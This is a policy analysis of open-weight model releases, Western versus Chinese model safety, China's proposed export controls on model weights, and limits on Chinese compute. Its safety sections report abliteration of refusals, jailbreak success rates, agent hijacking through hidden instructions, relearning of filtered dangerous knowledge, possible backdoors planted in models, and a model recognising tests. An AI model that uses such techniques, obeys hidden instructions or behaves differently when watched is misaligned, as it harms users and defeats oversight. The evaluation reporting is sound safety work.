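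Open weights bring in little direct revenue, so delay often makes a developer money. Just Security concedes that downloads alone do not lead to products or income. Artzi, a Cornell academic who also works for Google DeepMind, notes that volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but someone has to pay for the hardware and electricity to train a model. AI Frontiers suggests that only companies with another profitable business can afford to give strong models away. Meta earns its money elsewhere, so influence may be worth the expense.

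Artzi calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own. If Western developers delay release, researchers can still study language models using Chinese weights, but they can't examine the delayed model's weights. That loss matters if millions of people are using the model.

### How far a developer can wait

How many users a developer loses by waiting depends largely on how its model compares with open rivals on the day it publishes. Suppose the model starts a points ahead of the best open one, and the best open score rises by v points a month. After a release lag of L months, the remaining lead is

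a − v × L.

Epoch's 2026 figures put the best closed model about 8 points ahead on the ECI, with the frontier rising by about 1.25 points a month. If open models improve at the same pace, a developer with the best closed model would be in this position:

| Release lag | Lead over the best open model at publication |
|---|---|
| 0 months | 8 points |
| 3 months | 4.25 points |
| 6 months | 0.5 points |
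| 9 months | −3.25 points |
| 12 months | −7 points |

The leading developer could wait six months and still publish the best open model in the world, though only narrowly. The delay would also keep that general level of ability scarce for about as long. After that, each further month loses it users and adds little protection, except where a rival still lags in some dangerous skill.

Delay hurts a developer without a lead from the first day. Muse Spark 1.2 was already behind Kimi K3 when Meta began selling access, and two more Chinese models had passed it by the time Meta published the weights, though the wait gave some protection against casual misuse if the extra safety training needed that long.

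A developer can also stay just below the best open rival by publishing each model only once someone else has matched it. The developer loses users who always want the strongest weights but can still attract those who care more about size, ease of use or the country a model comes from. OpenAI did roughly this with gpt-oss. According to AI Frontiers, it approved the release partly because the model was weaker than the best closed models, and it launched the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model two days later. Judging by the download figures, gpt-oss seems to have lost few users as a result.

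A developer that publishes nothing gives up all of them, and its absence matters more when few other Western developers publish. Lambert and Brand put the combined downloads of the newer American publishers, led by Nvidia, at about 56 million by March 2026, roughly 6 per cent of Qwen's total and too few to make up for Meta's withdrawal. Reflection and Mistral now publish large models as well, so another developer's absence would probably harm builders less than one did that spring.

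Sequoia Capital proposes a compromise in which companies that won't release their weights could sell approved Western developers the right to train on their models' outputs. Sales would begin some time after launch and exclude the most sensitive biological and cyber abilities. The seller would keep its weights and filters, and American developers would no longer need to train on a Chinese model's outputs. But if a buyer published the model it had trained, some of the closed model's abilities would become public anyway, so the seller would have to decide which abilities to exclude before selling.

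## Are Western open models safer than Chinese ones?

The case for earlier Western releases is stronger if Western models are safer than the Chinese ones they would replace. Western models offer little extra protection against someone who alters the weights, because people can remove the trained refusals from any open model. In government tests of models as released, Chinese models have generally done worse than American ones at refusing harmful requests and resisting manipulation, but almost all the American models in those tests were closed. Western developers usually publish more about their safety testing.

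### Removing the refusals

After OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, hundreds of "abliterated" versions appeared, according to Özcan and colleagues. Abliteration means altering a model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests. CAISI warns that its own refusal tests measure only how easily people can misuse a model through prompts, so they understate what someone willing to change the weights could do.

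A skilled attacker therefore has little reason to care where a model comes from and is interested in what it can do once it stops refusing. By that standard, gpt-oss was no safer than its Chinese rivals. After OpenAI's researchers altered it to test the worst case, it matched or beat three unaltered Chinese models on biology tests.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer may get more lasting protection by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They filtered the data as follows:

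1. They had another language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons.
2. They flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms.
3. For one version of the model, they removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the total. For another, a small classifier reread the flagged documents in the final part of the training data and kept the harmless ones.

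The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about background knowledge for biological weapons, but no worse on general tests. On a version of the questions that made guessing harder, they did no better than chance.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models. Protections added after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps (a step is one small update to the weights). The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of relevant text. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly weakened one of the best protections added after training.

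The protection is still limited. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run a hundred can easily run thousands more. They think an attacker would find it harder to obtain good training text than to run the steps. The dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Their models were also small, and multiple-choice questions can't show whether someone could carry out an attack.

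Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, are less hopeful. They trained models on proteins instead of text and left out data on viruses. Filtering weakened the models' performance on viral proteins, especially in the larger models. But fine-tuning on relevant data restored it with modest computing power, and they estimate that undoing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would also take little for someone with suitable data. Both teams conclude that the main obstacle to undoing filtering is getting the data, so filtering probably protects best where dangerous knowledge is scarce.

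*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) presents a newer method that makes relearning harder by alternating ordinary training on filtered data with steps that push the model away from the unwanted subject. The experiments used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. In a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to recover that knowledge as after filtering alone. The strongest open models are hundreds of times larger, and it is unclear whether the advantage holds at that size.

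O'Brien and colleagues think filtering training data works for precise facts, which come from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Cyberattack skills may be especially hard to filter out because they overlap so much with ordinary programming, which many customers want models to do.

### Who filters?

The developers known to filter their training data are mostly American. OpenAI removed some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training gpt-oss. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI reused the filters from GPT-4o and roughly halved the data it took from several biology datasets. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes "considerable safety filtering" for the open model, aimed at a broad range of harms including hate speech, child abuse and dangerous instructions. Anthropic, which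 keeps its strongest models closed, has also experimented with filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers who mentioned filtering said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. The examples they cite are all American, as are those that Maiwald and colleagues give for general language models. The lack of Chinese examples is weak evidence that Chinese developers do not filter, since they may not have described it. The American examples also call for caution, because the altered gpt-oss did not lag behind the Chinese models on biology despite OpenAI's filtering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it remains hard to evaluate how well such safeguards would withstand real attacks.

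### Harmful requests

Most people use a model without altering it, so its behaviour as released still matters. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt worded to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

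CAISI's later tests included other Chinese models, but nothing in the table compares a wide range of Western open models with Chinese ones.

| Evaluation | Chinese open-weight models | Western open-weight models | Western closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | gpt-oss | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026, safeguards | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 | None | Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
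| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 | None | American models, not named |

In the July 2026 safeguard tests, CAISI ran the closed models with their filters on, as the public uses them, and the Chinese models with no filters, as a company would if it downloaded them and added none. This fairly compares a closed service with an unmodified download. But it measures the effect of openness as much as nationality, because a Western developer's filters also stop protecting anyone once the weights are public.

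The best evidence on a Western open model comes from the 2025 evaluation. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's models gave detailed answers to requests about phishing, malware and similar subjects in 95 to 100 per cent of tests, while the American models complied in 5 to 12 per cent. If the American models included gpt-oss, then gpt-oss was far harder to misuse through prompts than DeepSeek's models, even with no outside filter. Muse Spark Open is too new for much outside testing. Meta reported that the first hosted Muse Spark complied with fewer requests for help with cyberattacks than any comparable model, but Meta was testing its own product, and the version it later opened was a different one.

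How often GLM-5.2 refused depended heavily on the type of request. CAISI gave it 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and it refused most of them, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten longer tasks that required it to build a working attack step by step. The requests in those tasks were technical and not openly malicious, and a defender might make the same ones. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so getting past a refusal did not always produce anything useful.

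Kimi K3, released openly the following month, was similar. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks.

SaferAI, the non-profit where Papadatos works, also tested GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web, the model refused none of the cyberattack and biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. These refusals prevent some misuse, but they also make Claude less useful to defenders, who need help with the same work. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during the July break-in.

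### Are these results independent?

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and its duties include helping to advance American leadership in AI. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". An agency with that duty might choose tests that American models do well on, even if it runs every test honestly.

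*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found similar weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale broke its safety rules in 11.67 per cent of ordinary tests and 45.33 per cent of tests with jailbreaks, while Anthropic's Claude models stayed near zero in both. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a closed Chinese model, broke them in only 0.33 per cent of ordinary tests and about 11 per cent of tests with jailbreaks, so not all Chinese developers share DeepSeek's poor results.

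*ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for models used in education, found that Chinese models refused 94.7 to 99.7 per cent of the requests in one group of tests, compared with 39.5 to 50.4 per cent for American models. Some of those requests concerned region-specific topics, so part of the difference may reflect national views on what a teaching tool should refuse. But when testers used prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, GPT-5.4 scored 100 per cent and Claude 90.2, while several Chinese models scored between 40 and 70.

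Western origin does not guarantee safety either. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, a non-profit, found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Together, the tests support the conclusion that the best American closed models resist jailbreaks better than most Chinese open ones. They give much less information about how Mistral's or Reflection's models would compare.

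### Hijacked agents

People increasingly let models work alone with tools such as an email account. An attacker can then hide instructions in a message or web page that the model will read, which CAISI calls agent hijacking. The victim is the person using the model, so the attack works without anyone removing the model's refusals. The model's behavior as released therefore matters more than it does when the user misuses it.

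CAISI found in 2025 that agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow hidden malicious instructions than agents running on leading American models. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI tried 31 public attacks that hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system that kept inventing new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models CAISI evaluated, but fewer than the closed American ones. CAISI reported this progress by a Chinese developer, which is a small reason to trust its less flattering findings.

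Meta says the hosted Muse Spark, like many comparable models, was vulnerable to adaptive jailbreaks and to hidden instructions when it worked as an agent. Telling whether Muse Spark Open or GLM-5.2 is harder to hijack would require running the same test on both.

### Political answers

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models were four times as likely as the American ones to repeat what it considered inaccurate or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. The rate depends heavily on language. In CAISI's later evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, the model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528, but 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These scores aren't comparable with those in the DeepSeek report because CAISI used a larger set of questions.

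A builder who needs an English-language programming assistant may never notice how Chinese models handle political subjects, but a publisher or school that works in Chinese will. Chinese law helps explain the developers' focus on politics. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher cited by The Next Web, notes that the country's AI rules concentrate more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. Chinese developers thus have a stronger legal reason to train models to refuse political requests than to refuse requests for exploits.

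### Hidden faults

Political training may also affect unrelated work. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. A company that tests a model's code with ordinary prompts would miss this fault. The finding doesn't show that DeepSeek intended it. Training a model to treat certain subjects as unwelcome might make all its work worse when those subjects come up, including coding. Repeating the test on Western and Chinese models, with subjects that are sensitive in other countries, would help to show whether the problem is specific to DeepSeek.

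A developer could also deliberately train a model to behave normally until a particular word or situation appears and then, for instance, to leave a security hole in the code it writes. Someone who slipped documents into the training data might do the same without the developer knowing. There is no well-established public case of a major developer, Chinese or Western, planting such behaviour in a released model, but that is only mildly reassuring, since such behaviour would be very hard to find.

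Anyone who downloads a model's weights can see every number in it, but no single number has a readable meaning. A behaviour comes from billions of them acting together, and researchers can trace only some behaviours to patterns inside a model. Testing can also miss a hidden behaviour, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and may not try the one that triggers it. Open weights do let many people test an identical copy for as long as they like, which a closed service does not allow, and let researchers look for suspicious patterns inside the model.

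A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Meta disclosed that its hosted model Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any other model that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had observed. If that affects its behaviour, good test results are weaker evidence of how this Western model will act in use.

### What developers disclose

Western developers have generally disclosed more about safety. OpenAI published its misuse tests of gpt-oss, while DeepSeek and Alibaba offered nothing comparable. Meta published safety results for successive hosted versions of Muse Spark, and its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) covers chemical and biological risks, loss of control, security practices and internal governance.

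Z.AI published much less about GLM-5.2. The Next Web reports that it released no safety framework and did not answer questions from the news site TechCrunch. CAISI notes that Z.AI reported no results on cyber ability, hijacking or safeguards. The company was more open about its next model, GLM-5.3. According to Axios, Z.AI warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Z.AI also helped write the risk framework by Tse and colleagues, but a general framework doesn't show what tests a company ran on a particular model.

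Western disclosure also has gaps, particularly about training data. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026) assessed Meta's public summary of the model's training data, and scored the document itself 72 for transparency but only 48 for usefulness. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* adds that Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. European law exempts genuinely open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose a systemic risk.

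A published report gives outsiders claims to check and lets a builder see known weaknesses before relying on the model, but it does not by itself make the model safer. Someone choosing between the two would have more of this material on Meta's Muse Spark Open than on GLM-5.2, but most of it would describe earlier, hosted versions.

### Would users switch?

A safer model reduces harm only if someone uses it in place of a more dangerous one. Criminals have little reason to switch, since they can remove the refusals from whichever model is most capable. Companies whose agents read outsiders' emails and documents have the most to gain. Suppose a fraction s of them change to a model that attackers hijack r times less often. If nothing else changes, the number of hijackings falls by the proportion

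s × (1 − 1/r).

If one company in five switched, it would prevent about 18 per cent of hijackings with CAISI's twelvefold difference, and about 13 per cent with only a threefold difference. The number of companies that switch therefore matters more than the size of the safety advantage, as long as the advantage is substantial. The twelvefold figure probably exaggerates what a Western open model could offer today, because CAISI compared DeepSeek's 2025 models with a group of mostly closed models, and GLM-5.2 has since improved on DeepSeek's.

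Safety doesn't seem to be the main reason builders choose a model. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence campaigns, attributes the spread of Chinese models to their high test scores and much lower prices. Builders who chose them for those reasons would need a Western alternative that was also good and cheap. A Western model can be more popular than a Chinese one. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had fewer than 5 per cent as many downloads from Hugging Face as OpenAI's gpt-oss had at the same age, according to CAISI, even though Kimi scored higher on most of CAISI's tests. But gpt-oss was also much smaller and easier to run, so its lead in downloads is not evidence that its users were looking for safety.

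Companies can also make a Chinese model safer by adding a filter. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A company that runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers could put a filter like this in front of it. Switching to a Western model may then improve safety less than it would if neither model had a filter.

Delay matters most for companies that would have switched from Chinese models to Meta's straight away. If Muse Spark 1.2 was already harder to hijack than those Chinese models in August, Meta's wait left these companies exposed for longer than necessary. If only the extra safety training made it harder to hijack, publishing in August would have given them a less resistant model sooner. Running CAISI's hijacking tests on the hosted version of 1.2 and on Muse Spark Open would show how much the extra training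 helped.

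## Will Chinese developers keep releasing their best weights?

The case against one developer delaying release on its own assumes that a rival will soon publish an equal model, and since 2025 that rival has usually been Chinese. The assumption still held in early December 2026. Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, on Hugging Face on 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). But eleven days later Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship closed, and by early December the Chinese government had proposed export licences for the weights of the most capable models.

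### Why they publish

A foreign bank that won't send its files to a server in China may still run a Chinese model on its own machines. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), open weights have won Chinese companies this kind of trust, as well as users and brand recognition, but have cost them revenue.

American export controls also leave Chinese companies short of the advanced chips they need both to serve customers and to train new models. Users abroad who download the weights supply their own computers, so they don't use the developer's chips. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, by the Stanford researcher Graham Webster (2026), lists this among the motives for open release and adds that DeepSeek's sudden fame showed start-ups how releasing weights attracts investors and staff. People who build on Alibaba's Qwen models may also buy the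 company's cloud services.

Free models put pressure on American prices too. In a March 2025 Financial Times commentary, *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models*, Yoon argued that companies cannot charge much for a closed model if an equally capable one is free. She also noted that outside developers improve open models at their own expense.

Some of these motives will last longer than others. Foreign distrust and the chip shortage would remain even if a Chinese company had the best model. Fame and recruitment matter most to little-known companies, and DeepSeek and Moonshot are now well known.

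### The pull of revenue

Once a company publishes its weights, other firms can sell access to the model, and customers spend little on open models relative to how much they use them, according to Vercel's figures. A start-up without another profitable business has to pay for training with investors' money, and a stock-market listing brings in shareholders who expect a return. Yoon warned in 2025 that Chinese companies might eventually restrict access for the same reasons as their American rivals.

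Among the big publishers, Alibaba has gone furthest toward keeping its best weights closed. On 16 November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion weights, as a paid service. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts it with earlier Qwen flagships, but Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max closed, and in July Webster counted the top products of both Alibaba and ByteDance as closed. According to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, Alibaba promised to release smaller versions of Qwen4 soon. Small models account for most Qwen downloads, so other developers will probably still be able to build mainly on Qwen while Alibaba sells access to its best model.

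Moonshot has tried to earn money without closing its model. It sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for about two weeks before publishing the weights. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. But a company that offers it to others as a service and earns more than $20 million a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot. If hosting companies comply and the agreements include payment, Moonshot gets some of the revenue it would otherwise lose.

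### Publishing a less dangerous model

A developer can also keep releasing weights but leave some abilities out. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In Moonshot's own tests, the released model solved 81 per cent of a difficult set of exploit problems, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version without the restrictions.

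The reduction may have protected very little. In the results that IT之家 reproduced, Moonshot reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same problems. Anyone could already download that model, so Moonshot could withhold only the improvement from 85.7 to 90.5 per cent. A Chinese developer acting alone therefore has the same problem as a Western one, since rivals may already have released comparable weights.

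The released model is also strong at cyberattacks by the standards of a few months earlier. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 per cent on ExploitBench, while the British and American institutes measured 32 per cent for Kimi K3 in July. The institutes may have run the test differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Closed models still led in Moonshot's comparison, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91 and GPT-6 Astra 100.

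Ding and Anderson connect these cuts with a government proposal published on 16 October. Moonshot announced its model a week later, which is little time to change the training data and train again, so it had probably decided on the cuts earlier. Officials may have influenced Moonshot before the proposal appeared, but none has said so.

### What the government has said and done

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster thinks some observers read too much into this line when they took it as a promise that open releases would continue. Xi's next point was about being aware of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about openness dates from a 2017 national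 AI plan, written before anyone was publishing large language models. The Commerce Ministry used the same words when it replied to an American advisory on distillation (Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*).

Earlier in July, Reuters reported that the ministry had held a month of meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* attributes the account to three people familiar with the talks.

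In October officials put a proposal in writing. The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that adds 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
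- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold, and that the largest had reached about a fifth of it. Four had passed the size threshold, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. DeepSeek's and Z.AI's models were below it, but their next ones could plausibly exceed it. The ranking condition could cover many more models, because a model might qualify by ranking high on one narrow measure.

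The draft controls would only lightly restrict open release. They would not apply to technology that is already public. A new model is not public until its developer releases it, so the first release could still need a licence, but the ministry says that "automatic authorization" may be available for open-sourcing. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, describes this as approval as soon as the company files. Selling API access to a model would need no licence, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Keeping the weights in China would therefore involve the least paperwork, which gives companies one more small reason to stay closed.

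The draft also proposes a complete ban on exporting AI technology for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson cited the risk of such attacks by non-state groups as a reason for the controls. If officials applied the ban to a general model that is good at hacking, its developer could not rely on automatic approval, which covers only restricted technologies, not banned ones. The ban could therefore give developers a stronger reason to remove cyber skills from their models than the licence requirement does.

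| Date in 2026 | Measure or statement | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Early July | Talks about limiting foreign access to the best models | Reported by unnamed sources |
| 17 July | Xi encourages open source and asks for security and control | Official speech |
| 16 October | Companies must register exports of the listed technologies | In force |
| 16 October | Licences for exporting the weights of the most capable models | Draft, with the consultation closed |
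| Early November | Economic planning agency says it is speeding up safety standards for AI | Announced |

Companies often have to deal with the registration rule and the proposed licences together, but only registration was compulsory by December. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by a Beijing law firm, says that registration applies when a company licenses model weights for use abroad. Akin considers it unsettled which other activities count. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the licensing rules as a proposal on 3 December.

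Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion weights, while registration was in force and the consultation was open. Officials evidently did not prevent the release of a model well above the proposed size threshold, which makes it less likely that they ordered Alibaba to withhold its smaller Qwen4-Max. Webster made a similar argument in July in his newsletter Transpacifica (*Is China about to constrain open AI models?*). DeepSeek and Moonshot had published strong models soon after Alibaba closed one in the spring, so he concluded that Alibaba had probably made a business decision. Moonshot may also have hurried, since companies have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final, as ChinaTalk points out.

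### What analysts expect

Analysts mostly expect tighter control eventually but disagree about what would trigger it. Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that researchers thought China was weighing security risks against an innovation strategy that had served it well. One of them, Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, thought China might decide its strongest models are too dangerous to release, especially with open weights.

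Webster doubts that Beijing would restrict releases out of fear of dissidents, because China already monitors its internet closely and running the most capable models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He finds a cyber threat to China's own interests a more plausible reason. In August he could point to the British and American finding that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models, but that is less reassuring now. Moonshot's newest model scores much higher, and CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Even so, officials in Beijing may tolerate attacks abroad more readily than attacks on Chinese hospitals or banks.

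*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which Chinese leaders loosen control when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. The October draft fits this pattern because it came after a summer of successful Chinese releases. But the paper also notes that a weak economy was pushing policy toward looser control, making the next move unusually hard to predict.

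Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not stopping model releases but is making clear that it can. The automatic licence supports her reading. Once every large release needs a licence, officials can hold one back by not approving it, without writing a new law. How easily they could do this depends on the final rules.

### If Chinese releases stopped

If one Chinese company stops releasing its weights, little changes for a Western developer as long as another Chinese company releases an equally capable model. But a government decision could stop all Chinese releases at once, and the gap would then depend on developers outside China that release their weights.

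By Lambert's ranking, Muse Spark Open was about level in October with Chinese models from June and July, so the best Western open model was three or four months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since moved further ahead. If Chinese releases stopped and Western publishers kept their pace, the four-to-seven-month gap that AISI measured for cyber skills might grow to about seven to eleven months. This estimate is rough because it adds a gap in general ability to a gap in cyber skills.

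If Chinese developers stopped releasing their best weights, Western publishers might not keep up their current pace, because some of them, like Thinking Machines, use Chinese models as teachers for their own. Sequoia Capital warns that these publishers rely on each new Chinese release. The Gulf states have money and computing power, and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has published its Falcon models since 2023. But K2 Think, a reasoning model that another Abu Dhabi institution released in 2025, was adapted from Qwen, a Chinese model.

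If Chinese developers stopped releasing their best weights, Reflection and Mistral would attract many of the builders who now use Chinese models, which should encourage both companies to release more. Nvidia would still want people to run open models on its chips, though some of its releases are specialised, such as a model that transcribes calls (PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*). Meta already keeps its best models closed, and without a stronger Chinese model to compete with, it could wait longer to release weights and still have the best open model.

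A Western developer's delay would then protect more. If the next equal model took nine months to appear instead of five, a nine-month lag would keep the capability scarce for all nine. Having fewer publishers would also make it less likely that one releases its weights while the others hold back. In the earlier example, where each rival had a 30 per cent chance of publishing, cutting the number of rivals from five to two lowers the chance that at least one publishes from 83 to 51 per cent. None of this applies to a model no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, because people would keep the copies they already have.

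If Chinese releases stopped, the delay would also hurt users more. Today a hospital or university that cannot get Meta's newest weights can download a Chinese model that is at least as good. Without new Chinese releases, it would have to use an older model, and the Western developer could no longer say that the delay deprived nobody. But the worry about losing builders to China would mostly disappear, since no new Chinese models would attract them.

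A developer that ties its release to its rivals' releases doesn't have to predict what Beijing will do, because its delay will lengthen automatically if rivals stop publishing. A fixed date that assumes Chinese releases will continue could be too early.

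## Will limits on Chinese computing power widen the gap?

Even if Beijing keeps allowing releases, US chip restrictions limit which models Chinese companies can train and publish. These companies publish the best open weights, so a chip shortage in China could widen the gap between open and closed models everywhere. It had not clearly done so by mid-2026. That autumn, the US government tightened its rules, American developers got better at blocking distillation, and at least one leading Chinese company fell behind schedule. The gap may well grow in 2027, but there is still little evidence for that.

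### What developers use chips for

An AI developer uses computing power to train its final model, run experiments that show how to train it, generate training examples with other models, and answer users' requests. Experiments take the largest share. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.AI (also called Zhipu), spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A company with few chips therefore tests fewer ideas and takes longer to learn which ones work.

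Serving users takes chips that could be used for research. Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting customers' demands took up most of the company's resources, according to Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips*. Publishing weights reduces some of this demand.

Most of the computing power at the leading American companies now goes into post-training. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026. The share for pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, would fall from 67 to 7 per cent over the same period. Much post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes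 many attempts at each kind of task. Chinese and American developers can pre-train on largely the same web text, but each needs its own chips to run these attempts.

### How many chips China has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power vary from 5 to 14 per cent, mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest figure, just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, and leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Five American companies owned more than 70 per cent. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate that about 10 per cent of the computing power delivered since 2022 had gone to China and 72 per cent to the United States.

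ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's computing power, including rented and smuggled chips, at the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, out of about 20 million worldwide. The true number could be from 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of the chips | H100 equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
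| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |

A colleague also reached 2.8 million by estimating the total from the work that Chinese models do instead of from chip sales. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since ChinaTalk concedes that both numbers could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

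The gap between individual companies is larger than the gap in the national figures. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Epoch AI lists 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for training Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and a speculative 5 × 10²⁶, about 86 times as many, for xAI's Grok 4. That comparison exaggerates the Chinese disadvantage, because Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. A fairer comparison may be between DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's o1, at a rough guess of ten times that.

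### What the controls restrict

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker versions for Chinese customers, and a year later the government restricted those too. Until April 2025, Nvidia then sold the H20, a chip that was poor at training models but good at running them for users. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that the controls loosened in January 2026, when officials began to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case. Separate limits on chipmaking equipment hold back China's own chip production.

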